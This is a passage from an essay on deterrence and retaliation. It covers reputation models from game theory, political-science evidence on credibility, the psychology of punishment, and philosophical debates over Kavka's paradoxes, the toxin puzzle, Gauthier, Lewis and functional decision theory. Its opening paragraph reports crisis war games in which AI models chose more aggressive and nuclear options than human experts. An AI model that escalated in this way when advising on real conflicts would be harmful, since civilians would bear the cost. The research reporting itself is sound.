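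The games are much weaker evidence about people. The models had been trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, but they had no cities or families to lose. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may partly depend on a fear that the models do not feel. He also suggests that the taboo may be weaker among people than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough. That may be true, but his games can't support it without human players for comparison. He cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive.

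## Punishing one act to prevent the next

Once the fence is up, suing leaves the neighbour 3 points worse off than letting it stand. But if he has a second boundary and the householder on that side is watching, suing might leave him better off overall, because losing 3 points now could deter the second householder from building, which would lose him 5.

Suppose the second householder will certainly build if the first fence stands, and that suing would raise the chance that he refrains by x. The lawsuit saves 5x on average, so it pays only if 5x is more than 3, which means that x must be above 60 percentage points. If n householders are watching, the condition is:

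5nx > 3

If three other people will want to build a fence, suing is worthwhile if it makes each of them more than 20 percentage points likelier to refrain. With thirty people, the threshold falls to 2 points. Challenges that may never come count for less, so if each of the three has only an even chance of ever wanting a fence, the threshold doubles to 40 points.

The formula assumes that the neighbour will let any later fence stand. If he has to sue every later builder to keep his reputation, each later fence costs him 8 instead of 5. With three later householders, always suing leaves him better off only if each is more likely than not to refrain from building.

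For the first lawsuit to deter the second householder, he must also learn something from it. If he already knows the neighbour's payoffs, he learns nothing. In Selten's game, the traders already know the chain store's payoffs, so the store has no reason to fight even the first of the 20.

### How a small doubt makes punishment worthwhile

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption in Selten's game, so that challengers think there is a small chance that the defender gains by punishing, perhaps because it "enjoys being tough". An ordinary defender, which loses by punishing, can imitate a tough one, which always punishes. But if the ordinary defender gives way even once, all later challengers know that it is ordinary, and they act.

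The example game is a case of their model on a different scale, so their results apply to it. Suppose two challengers remain, and each thinks there is a 10% chance the defender is tough. An ordinary defender has no reason to punish the last challenger, so that challenger refrains only if he thinks the defender is more than 40% likely to be tough.

In equilibrium, an ordinary defender can't always punish the first of the two acts, because the last challenger would then learn nothing from a punishment and would act anyway. Never punishing can't be its policy either, because a punishment would then prove toughness, and an ordinary defender would want to fake it. It punishes one time in six. The overall chance of punishment is therefore 25%, which is the 10% chance that the defender is tough plus a sixth of the other 90%. A challenger who sees a punishment puts the chance of toughness at 10/25,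 or 40%. He is then indifferent between acting and refraining, and in equilibrium he refrains 60% of the time. This 60-point increase in the chance that he refrains is exactly enough to offset an ordinary defender's loss from punishing.

The first of the two challengers acts because the overall chance of punishment, 25%, is below 40%. He would refrain if he thought the chance of toughness was above 16%, because the overall chance of punishment would then be above 40%. Each additional challenger multiplies the toughness threshold by 0.4 again.

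| Challengers left, including the present one | Chance of toughness above which the present one refrains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.07% |

With 20 challengers and a 10% chance that the defender is tough, the first 18 refrain. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, the first 13 refrain. They rarely see anyone punished, but they stay away because they can work out that an ordinary defender with many challengers still to come would punish them to protect its reputation.

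The effect fades near the end because the defender still loses 3 by punishing, while fewer acts remain to be prevented. In the 10% case, the nineteenth challenger acts. An ordinary defender gives way five times in six, and then the twentieth challenger acts too. Similarly, a shopkeeper who retires next week has much less reason to prosecute a thief than one who has just opened.

An impatient defender gets no benefit from the doubt. If an ordinary defender values each encounter less than 37.5% as much as the one before, it gives way at the first challenge, and the threshold stays at 40% however many challengers are left.

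Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt about the firm. In their model, any firm that can choose earns less in a given market from a price war than from sharing that market. But new rivals allow for a small chance that the firm isn't choosing and follows a fixed rule of always fighting or never fighting. Price wars also cost some firms more than others. A firm will pay more to keep its reputation when it has more markets left to protect, so as the number of remaining markets falls, the firms for which price wars are most expensive stop fighting first.

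Milgrom and Roberts suggest real examples. Early in the twentieth century, shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. When Folger's coffee entered the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House, the fierce price wars that followed may have helped persuade its owner, Procter & Gamble, not to enter New York City. But Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines cut their prices to deter future rivals.

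Punishment works less well when the challenger also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single challenger who returns repeatedly and might be the kind who gains by acting even when he is punished. An ordinary challenger then has a reason to keep acting, so that the defender will mistake him for that kind. Each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first, and both can lose for a long time even though neither is as tough as it pretends.

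In these models, even a slight doubt is enough to make early punishment rational, and a one-in-a-thousand doubt is more plausible than perfect certainty. The models' assumptions about the audience are much stronger. They assume that every challenger sees every earlier encounter and draws the right conclusion from it, and that a single concession ruins a reputation permanently. Foreign governments may pay less attention, or may think that a government's concession over one island reveals little about whether it would concede another.

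### Whether past actions make later threats believable

Leaders often act as though their reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, mention a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam. Ten years later, after America had lost the war, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and President Ford responded aggressively to show that the United States still had resolve.

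Some political scientists think that punishing one act to prevent the next is wasted effort. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, examined three European crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina, to see whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. He argued that people explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they welcome by its circumstances. When a rival backs down, as they wanted, they attribute it to circumstances such as an unprepared army, and don't expect the rival to back down next time. A state therefore can't easily get a reputation for weakness among its enemies, though it may get one for firmness.

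The 2007 article *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* argues that biased observers can refuse to credit a state with resolve even after it has stood firm. Its evidence is how militant Islamists have perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s.

Daryl Press made the broadest case against reputation in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied what Nazi leaders expected of their opponents in the 1930s and what American officials expected of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found that both groups predicted what an opponent would do from its military power and what it had at stake, rather than from its record of backing down. Ted Hopf had similarly found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

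Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) objects that power and interests are not an alternative to reputation. If a country gives up one colony, others may conclude it doesn't care much about colonies. If a minister in another country later says it has little interest in a second colony, he is relying on that concession, even if he never mentions it. Ministers are also more likely to think about the past before a crisis than during one, when they have troop movements and new messages to interpret.

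Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British colony that it claimed, fits this account. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred to make deals over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. He wrongly concluded that Britain would not use force. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that the Argentines discussed these precedents before they invaded, so a historian who studied only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct sign that reputation had mattered.

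For a broader test, they used a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and border violations as well as fighting. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and reduced the weight of that event by a tenth each year until it reached zero. They then checked whether other countries were more likely to start a dispute with that country. They excluded disputes that the country started itself, since a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to repair its image. The table gives their main estimates.

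| What the country did in the previous year | Chance of a new challenge, compared with a country that had not done so in the past ten years |
|---|---|
| Yielded without using force | More than twice as high |
| Yielded, leaving out later challenges by the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded in a dispute over territory | More than 15 times as high for new territorial disputes |
| Fought and won | About a third lower |

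The first estimate adjusts for how many disputes the country had recently been in. Without that adjustment, it is above two and a half. Yielding over something other than territory had no statistically significant effect on later territorial challenges. The effect of yielding over territory did not end when a country changed leaders.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that past conduct doesn't matter at all. They are less conclusive about why it matters, because countries don't back down at random. A government that is short of money or close to a coup may yield this year and be challenged next year because of that weakness, even if nobody has drawn any lesson from its conduct. The effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjusted for military strength, and also when they allowed for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but neither adjustment accounts for such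 temporary weaknesses. The figure for territory probably also includes rivals who came back for more of the same land.

Doubling a small risk may not justify a war either. Suppose that 20 states might each challenge a defender, with a 1% chance each year, and that backing down doubles this chance in the first year, with the increase shrinking to nothing over a decade. Backing down then leads to about 1.1 extra challenges. At a cost of 5 each, they outweigh the 3 that it would have cost to punish the first act. With only ten possible challengers, the expected loss is 2.75, and the defender should let the act pass. (The 1% is invented.)

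Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online magazine War on the Rocks, doubted that their statistics measure reputation at all. She also argued that Saddam Hussein fully believed an American threat against him and resisted anyway. Her example shows that a credible threat can fail, but it leaves open whether reputation helps make threats credible.

Other kinds of evidence support the idea that governments learn from each other's conduct. *What American Credibility Myth?* notes that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. In disputes between states, however, several studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors found that a country fared worse against the same opponent after being conciliatory, but often after bullying it too.

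Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) reviewed a group of new books in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*. They saw progress towards the two camps agreeing that reputation matters and on when observers are most likely to rely on it. They also thought that researchers had focused too much on reputations for resolve rather than other kinds, and still knew little about the psychology of the people who judge reputations.

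Observers may even learn from events that have nothing to do with foreign policy. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. According to Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that officials in Moscow were impressed. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show that Moscow was deterred, but it suggests that a leader's reputation can grow without a war.

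A country may also be credible without a reputation for resolve. The political scientist Joshua Byun argued this from survey data in an interview with the Cato Institute, which favours fewer American commitments abroad. He also discussed what allies thought after the United States left Afghanistan in 2021. Casler concludes that the evidence supports neither those who predict disaster after every concession nor those who think there is "nothing to see here". That seems right. A concession is most dangerous when the same rival, or another with a similar claim, is likely to return soon.

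### What "restoring deterrence" would require

Governments often justify retaliation by saying it will restore deterrence. Goldman (2015) recounts in *Navigating Deterrence* that Israeli officials described their aims in Gaza this way in November 2012 and again in the summer of 2014. They wanted to stop rocket fire by punishing Hamas and other groups more severely for it.

A strike deters the next attack only if it changes what someone expects. If Hamas was already almost sure that Israel would retaliate, another strike could hardly make it more certain. The strike could still deter by showing that the penalty was larger than Hamas had thought. But if Hamas had judged both the chance and the size of the penalty correctly and fired anyway, a strike of the usual size would only confirm what it had already decided to accept. Officials who talk of restoring deterrence should therefore be able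 to say what the attacker had misjudged.

The choice of targets can also suggest whether a strike is meant to deter. In 2013, after the Syrian government used chemical weapons, the United States considered a military strike. Goldman argues that a strike meant to deter President Assad from using them again should have threatened whatever he valued most, such as the Hezbollah units fighting for him, even if they had no connection with chemical weapons. If the aim was only to punish him, or to destroy his means of doing it again, there was a much stronger reason to limit the strike to targets connected with those weapons. But the choice of targets isn't decisive evidence, because a strike confined to chemical weapons units would also make it very clear to Assad which act he was being punished for, and so how to avoid another strike.

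The target also needs a way to avoid further harm. In March 2011 President Obama told the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, to comply with a United Nations resolution or face military action. But two weeks before the bombing began, Obama had said that Qaddafi must leave power. Goldman thinks this may have convinced Qaddafi that he could only fight to the end or surrender unconditionally. A government that wanted to deter him would have had to let him stay in power if he spared civilians.

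Deterrence and revenge are easiest to tell apart in unusual cases. If an attack fails completely, the attackers may still need a heavy penalty to dissuade them from trying again, even though there is little harm to avenge. Revenge would be the main reason to punish an attack that did terrible harm but that nobody could ever repeat. A government that cared only about deterrence would see no point in a retaliatory strike that nobody would ever hear about, whereas an angry one might find it satisfying.

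A lull in attacks after a strike is weak evidence that the strike deterred anyone. The strike may have destroyed the rockets, which would prevent attacks without making anyone less willing to launch them. Governments also tend to strike after unusually heavy attacks, and lighter ones would often have followed anyway. Israel's second operation came less than two years after the first. The first may have failed, or it may have brought many months of relative calm, depending on what Hamas would have done without it.

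### What people want when they punish

The motives are easier to separate in a laboratory, where an experimenter can remove any future benefit the punisher might gain from punishing. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money. A student could keep the money or put some of it into a common project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so contributing a unit cost the contributor a net 0.6 but earned the group 1.6 in total.

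In some rounds the students saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to make someone else lose 3. They knew that the groups changed every round and that no two students would meet twice, so no one could gain by getting another student to contribute more later. More than four-fifths of them still punished at least once, and most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on people who had contributed less. When asked, the students said they would be angry at someone who contributed very little.

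The punishment deterred people, although the benefit went to whoever met the punished students next rather than to the punisher. A student who kept all 20 units came out 12 ahead, and the rest of the group could wipe out that gain by spending 4 units between them. Contributions rose in the rounds with punishment and fell in the rounds without it. Outside a laboratory, people are seldom certain that they will never see someone again, so the students may have brought into the experiment a habit that usually protects their reputations. If so, the habit has a strategic explanation even though the students weren't making that calculation themselves.

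In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley and the law professor Paul Robinson asked people to choose sentences for crimes that varied in seriousness and in how likely the police were to catch the offender. The sentences depended on the seriousness and moral wrongness of the crime and hardly at all on the chance of detection, although a penalty meant to deter has to be larger when offenders are less likely to face it. In another study, participants said they strongly favoured deterrence as a reason for punishing but still chose sentences according to what the offender deserved.

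So people can sincerely say they are deterring crime when they are actually giving offenders the punishment they think those offenders deserve. The same could be true of voters and ministers who say that a bombing will restore deterrence. However, the participants were sentencing invented criminals and had no responsibility for the consequences, while a government has advisers whose job is to consider the consequences.

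### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that wanting revenge for its own sake can be useful because it isn't a calculation. In his example, Jones has a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can go to court to get it back and have Smith jailed, but he would lose $300 in earnings. Smith can safely steal the briefcase if he knows that Jones cares only about money. But if he knows that the theft would make Jones furious enough to give up the $300, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to go to court.

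If the neighbour in the example game is angry enough that the satisfaction of suing is worth more than 3 to him, his anger commits him to suing as well as a contract or a solicitor would. He is also the tough defender that Kreps and Wilson describe, so his existence protects calmer people. If one neighbour in ten is like him, a calm neighbour with many boundaries can deter most fence-builders by behaving like an angry one.

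This doesn't help a calm neighbour with a single boundary, because one in ten is well below the 40% he needs. The angry neighbour is no better off unless the householder can tell the two apart. Frank thought people often could, because a flushed face or a shaking voice is hard to fake. This is the weakest part of his argument, since people who benefit from seeming angry have good reason to practise. Reiter judged that the leaders who pretended to be mad had failed, which suggests that governments, at least, can't rely on pretence.

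A real taste for revenge also hurts the avenger whenever it fails to deter. If Smith doesn't know about Jones's temper and steals the briefcase, Jones gives up $300 to recover $200. But anger still gives a reason to fight at the end of the series, where a reputation loses its value. The calm chain store has no reason to fight in the twentieth and last town, but an owner who hates intruders will fight there too.

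## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

A calm defender with nobody left to deter has no obvious reason to carry out a threat that has failed. After a nuclear attack, the crews of a country's surviving submarines may be in that position. Their readiness to fire may have been the country's best protection, but it is much less clear that they should fire now.

Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million, most of them civilians who had no say in the attack. The enemy has a 50% chance of attacking a country that it knows will not retaliate, but only a 1% chance of attacking one that will. Intending to retaliate cuts the expected number of deaths from 50 million to 2 million (1% of 200 million). But once the attack has happened, retaliating raises the number of deaths from 100 million to 200 million. Because retaliating would double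 the deaths, intending to retaliate saves lives on average only if it more than halves the chance of an attack.

### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called a case like this a "special deterrent situation". A defender is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
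2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. Both the offence and the threatened response would do very great harm, and the response would do about as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence did occur, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond.

The first condition rules out cases where a bluff would be enough. Kavka thought bluffing was usually promising, so few real cases would meet it. But spies may find out that a government is bluffing, and he noted that strategists such as Herman Kahn often insisted that nuclear deterrence needs a real intention to retaliate.

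He also assumed that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the condition about risk so that even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong could accept the assumption.

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. In the example, forming the intention saves 48 million lives on average, at a 1% risk of a massacre. Yet intending to do wrong normally seems wrong in itself. A man who is loading his gun to shoot his neighbour when the neighbour drops dead seems about as bad as a murderer. The philosopher Anthony Kenny condemned nuclear deterrence on this principle. Kavka replied that most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also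 changes what other people do. If it works, the intended act never happens, and the person who forms the intention may have no wish to retaliate.

According to the second paradox, a rational and morally good person can't form this intention. He knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If he doesn't accept them as conclusive, he isn't good, and if he accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, he isn't rational. He can vow to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person can form it, so some bad people can perform a right action that rational, good people can't.

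The third paradox is that a good person might therefore be right to corrupt himself. A defender can leave the decision to a solicitor or a machine that is sure to retaliate, and Kavka points out that the defender can also leave it to his own future self. He might enter a re-education programme, hoping he will come to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

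Thomas Nagel called it incoherent to say that someone could be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity, because a justified act would preserve it. Kavka answered that it can be right to start corrupting oneself even though this later produces a worse person. A defender can also bluff while he tries to corrupt himself, so he need not choose between the two even if bluffing seems more likely to succeed. If a country already has vengeful officers, the same reasoning implies that it might be wrong for them to reform.

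Kavka thought the first paradox was a good reason to make an exception to the rule against wrongful intentions. He found the other two much harder to accept and saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case in which nobody else gets hurt. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they have the intention at midnight, the money will be in their account hours before it is time to drink, and they don't have to drink to keep it.

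Suppose a man will receive a million dollars if, tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make him ill for a day. Most people would accept a day's illness for that much money. But by tomorrow afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill. He can work this out tonight by backward induction, so he expects not to drink, and he can't sincerely intend to do something he is sure he won't do. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention but not to drink. In the same way, the fact that a readiness to retaliate would prevent a war is no reason to retaliate once the war has come.

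The puzzle depends on the billionaire reading intentions perfectly. Wapner (2024) replaced him with a fallible lie detector, and cited estimates that real ones are right about 70% to 80% of the time, for true and false statements alike. If the figure is 75%, someone who falsely claims that he will drink has a one-in-four chance of being believed, so he gains $250,000 on average without becoming ill.

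### Gauthier's first answer

In 1984 David Gauthier argued that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to act on it if the threat fails. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs his argument as starting from the premise that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Gauthier then reasons that intending to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected results, so retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh observes that this looks like concluding that something is true because it would be useful if it were.

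Gauthier had a better argument, based on dispositions, or settled ways of choosing. Someone who always picks the act with the best results from that moment on can't make a believable threat to retaliate. Someone who adopts the most useful disposition and sticks to it can make such a threat, so he can expect to do better. Gauthier thought that this person's retaliation is rational because it expresses a disposition that was worth having.

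The philosopher Mark Vorobej used this test to argue against him. Before an attack, the most useful disposition is to retaliate if attacked, but once the attack has happened, the most useful disposition is not to retaliate. So if an act is rational when it expresses the most useful disposition, retaliating after the attack is irrational. A rational person can foresee this, so they can't form the intention to retaliate in the first place.

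Gauthier answered that the defender had already allowed for the chance of failure when he chose his disposition, so considering the failure after the attack would count it twice. MacIntosh seems right to reply that the choice has changed. Before the attack, the disposition might have saved 100 million people, but now it can only kill another 100 million.

### Gauthier's retreat

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up his defence of nuclear threats but still held that people should often keep commitments that have become a burden. His new test was roughly that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made one.

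He illustrates it with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first asks for help and promises to help in return, although he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will know or care whether he kept his word. Once he has received help, he would do best to leave without returning it. But he is better off exchanging help than harvesting alone, so his promise passes the test.

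Drinking the toxin passes too, because someone who gets the million and drinks is better off than someone who never formed the intention. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He argued that anyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth set to deliver the toxin at the required time, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would earn the same million without the miserable night.

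Threats normally fail the test. If the neighbour threatens to sue and the householder builds the fence anyway, suing leaves the neighbour at −8, whereas he would be at −5 if he had never made the threat. He should therefore let the fence stand. The nuclear threat fails for the same reason, because retaliating would leave 200 million people dead instead of 100 million.

Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a successful policy. Suppose the chain store has a policy of fighting every trader who opens a shop, and has earned 95 because the policy kept the first 19 out. If the twentieth opens and the chain fights him, it still has 95, compared with the 40 it would have made with no policy. It can therefore rationally fight the last trader, even though no others will be watching. The exception doesn't cover what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat. Carrying out such a threat would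 lose more than the whole policy had gained, so a rational person can't sincerely make one, however unlikely it is to fail.

The test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if nobody helps him. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, so a promise to return the help is worth 6.4 to him on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without making it, so under the test he should break it. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help, because a promise that holds only if all goes well is worth 8 to him and he can get 9 by not helping.

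MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that following this test means accepting a much larger risk of being attacked to avoid a small risk of having to do something terrible. In the nuclear example, expected deaths rise from 2 million back to 50 million. He also extends Vorobej's objection to promises, arguing that once the farmer has had his help, the most useful intention he can form is to leave for Florida. In correspondence with MacIntosh, Gauthier had replied to a similar point that a farmer who reasons like this would be known to make empty promises, so it can't be the most useful way to reason. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier never described a way of reasoning that would stop the farmer from changing his mind.

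### Judging the intention and the act separately

David Lewis argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that the two judgments need not match. If the case really is as Kavka describes it, the defender should form the intention to retaliate but should not retaliate. Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

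Lewis took the same view of people. An officer who has made himself ready to retaliate has done the best he could for his country, and is also prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis thought such an officer was a strange mixture of good and evil, and that only somebody who had to send him to heaven or hell would need an overall verdict on him.

This is the simplest answer to the first paradox, but it helps little with the second, because it doesn't explain how a rational person comes to have the intention. Lewis considers the related difficulty that a person who gave himself an intention would have to give himself a desire that would move him to carry it out, and acting on that desire might then seem rational. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with most of his other desires.

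Lewis didn't think real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After an attack, a president would know that many explosions had occurred, but not how much of the country was left or what the enemy would do next. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, or help end the war before everything was lost. It might also be useless or provoke another attack, but nobody could know in advance that it would achieve nothing but revenge. A government's intention can therefore be to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation would be right when the time came.

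He thought this intention provided "deterrence galore". Even a strike aimed only at missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy could not be sure that an angry government would stop there. This doubt could itself help deter an attack.

| Defender | Chance of attack | Deaths if attacked | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not retaliate, and the enemy knows it | 50% | 100 million | 50 million |
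| Will not retaliate, but the enemy is unsure | 1.5% | 100 million | 1.5 million |
| Will certainly retaliate | 1% | 200 million | 2 million |

The defender in the middle row is more likely to be attacked than the one in the bottom row, but fewer people die on average. A real intention to retaliate is better only if it makes an attack less than half as likely as it would be when the enemy is merely unsure whether the defender will retaliate.

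The possibility that a bluff might work doesn't solve Kavka's paradox, because he stipulated that it wouldn't. Lewis made the same point, and offered his argument only as a reason to think that governments rarely face the paradox. Kavka and Kenny replied that the paradox must still be in the background, because the lesser threats depend on a final threat to retaliate in kind for an all-out attack on cities, and that retaliation could only be revenge. Lewis answered that nobody could recognize an all-out attack as such while it was happening. He thought that a government would be wrong to intend useless revenge, because deterrence didn't require it.

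That last claim is empirical, and the evidence for it is weaker than Lewis suggests. He points out that a much smaller American arsenal had seemed to deter Stalin, but Stalin may not have wanted to attack. Even so, his argument, like those of Waltz and Bundy, is convincing for an attack on the defender's homeland but less so for an attack on an ally. It also depends on the enemy being unsure whether the defender would retaliate. If a government convinced everyone that it would never take revenge, and the enemy thought retaliation could serve no other purpose, the government would move from the middle row of the table to the top one.

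### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks the defender should retaliate, but only after changing what he wants. He keeps the orthodox rule that an act is rational if it best serves the desires a person has when he acts. A defender who wants to minimize harm would best serve that desire by replacing it with a desire to minimize all harm *except* any he had to threaten in order to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, he will want to retaliate, so retaliating will be rational. Because he can foresee this, he can sincerely intend to retaliate.

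This avoids Vorobej's objection, because the new desire gives the defender no reason to go back to the old one after the attack. MacIntosh adds that the defender needn't retaliate if he learns that his threat could never have made the attack less likely, for example because the attacker was indifferent to retaliation. According to MacIntosh, the defender also doesn't need hypnosis or a pill to change his desires, because a fully rational person's desires would change by themselves whenever the change would serve those desires, just as his beliefs change when he gets new evidence.

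Many philosophers would call it bad faith to acquire a desire because it is useful to have. MacIntosh replies that theories that forbid this are inconsistent, because they require people to do whatever advances their desires, which here includes acquiring the new desire, but also forbid the resulting intention.

The comparison with beliefs is the weakest part of MacIntosh's case. Dark clouds are evidence that it will rain, but a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin is no evidence that the toxin is worth drinking. Someone who can't make himself want to drink it doesn't seem irrational. The proposal is also very close to Kavka's self-corruption. MacIntosh says the defender needn't become a total monster, because he still cares about every other kind of harm, but the people he would kill are as innocent as before.

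### Choosing the rule instead of the act

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. It assumes that others may predict an agent's choice by working through the same reasoning the agent will use. The agent should therefore ask which decision would be best for that reasoning to produce, counting the decision's effect on anyone who predicts it. In the version where the agent chooses a whole policy, it picks the one that does best on average and follows it even when another act would be better in the case at hand.

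If the billionaire can predict whether an agent will drink, the rule "drink" is worth a million dollars minus a day's illness and "don't drink" is worth nothing, so the agent drinks. In the original nuclear example, the rule "retaliate" leads to 2 million expected deaths and "don't retaliate" to 50 million, so the agent retaliates. Unlike Gauthier's farmer, an agent who chooses whole policies can't drop a promise once it has turned out badly.

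The survivor of an attack may object that he knows deterrence has failed. The rule of retaliating may have been excellent on average, but that can't help anyone now, and following it would kill another 100 million people. A supporter of the theory can answer that every retaliation comes after an attack, so an exception for attacks that have already happened would cancel the threat. An enemy who foresaw the exception would have expected no retaliation, and the chance of attack would have been 50% all along.

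This answer depends on how well the enemy can predict what the defender would do. The billionaire is supposed to read minds, but a foreign government has to judge from submarines, speeches and past conduct. If a commander's private decision not to fire would have made no difference to that judgment, then refusing to fire loses nothing and saves 100 million lives. Suppose that a real readiness to retaliate lowers the chance of attack only from 3% to 2%, because the enemy is mostly reacting to the missiles it can see. The rule "retaliate" then leads to 4 million expected deaths and the rule "don't retaliate" to 3 million. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether to retaliate unless we know how closely the enemy's expectations follow the defender's real decision, which nobody has measured.

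The same reasoning can support a policy of ignoring all threats, which Parfit discussed. Gauthier thought that rational people might resist threats in this way, and that making threats might therefore be irrational in a world of fully rational people.

### From the right to threaten to the right to punish

A judge who sentences a thief faces a milder form of the problem. The threat of prison failed to prevent this theft, and the sentence can't undo it. Anyone who justifies punishment by deterrence has to argue that it will help prevent future thefts. Retributivists hold instead that the offender deserves to suffer in proportion to the wrong he did, so they would have a reason to punish him even if nobody would ever commit another crime. Critics reply that a punishment which helps nobody only adds suffering.

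A retributivist has a reason to try the leaders who ordered a nuclear attack, since they surely deserve punishment, but no reason to bomb their cities. Kavka pointed out that retaliation would also kill many millions of innocent people. Lewis thought that most victims of an American counterattack would be people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear, so the revenge would almost entirely miss those who deserved it.

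Deterrence alone could justify punishing an innocent person. Suppose the police can't find an arsonist, and convicting an innocent drifter would frighten other people out of setting three fires. If only the number of crimes matters, the court should convict him, provided the public believes he is guilty. Supporters of deterrence can reply that such frauds tend to come out, and that people who might go to prison even if they are innocent have less reason to obey the law. These are good reasons not to frame people as a regular policy, but they make the injustice depend on the chance of discovery and don't protect a drifter whose innocence would stay secret.

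Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, instead derived the right to punish from the right to threaten, which he based on the right to protect oneself. He imagined devices that would automatically penalize anyone who committed a crime. People may set up such a device and warn others about it, he argued, because the threat protects them much as a fence does. If the device may impose the penalty, then a court that imposes the same one doesn't violate the offender's rights either.

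It isn't obvious that the second right follows. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, first presented in 1987, Farrell asks how warning someone of a harm could help justify inflicting it after she ignores the warning. A man who puts up a sign saying that he will shoot anyone who walks on his lawn doesn't gain the right to shoot them. Farrell still defends some deterrent violence by appealing to earlier threats, but the lawn example suggests that a threat can justify a punishment only if there was a right to make the threat.

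Like Gauthier in 1984, Quinn defends carrying out a threat by first defending the threat itself. But Quinn has to show only that punishing the thief doesn't wrong him, whereas Gauthier had to show that the defender has good reason to retaliate. The thief also had a fair chance to avoid prison by not stealing. Quinn's argument therefore doesn't extend to nuclear retaliation against civilians in an enemy city, who have no such chance because they don't decide whether their government attacks.

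It doesn't support convicting the drifter either, since the threat was to punish people who set fires and he set none. But Quinn did not think deterring others was enough to justify punishing even a guilty aggressor, because that would use him as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagrees, and argues that Quinn's own starting point, the right of self-protection, can support punishing an aggressor in order to deter. The more a theory allows people to be used to deter others, the more it has to explain why only the guilty may be used. David Boonin argues that the self-defence justification would allow punishing the innocent and punishing the guilty too harshly. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, replies that a suitable version avoids both results.

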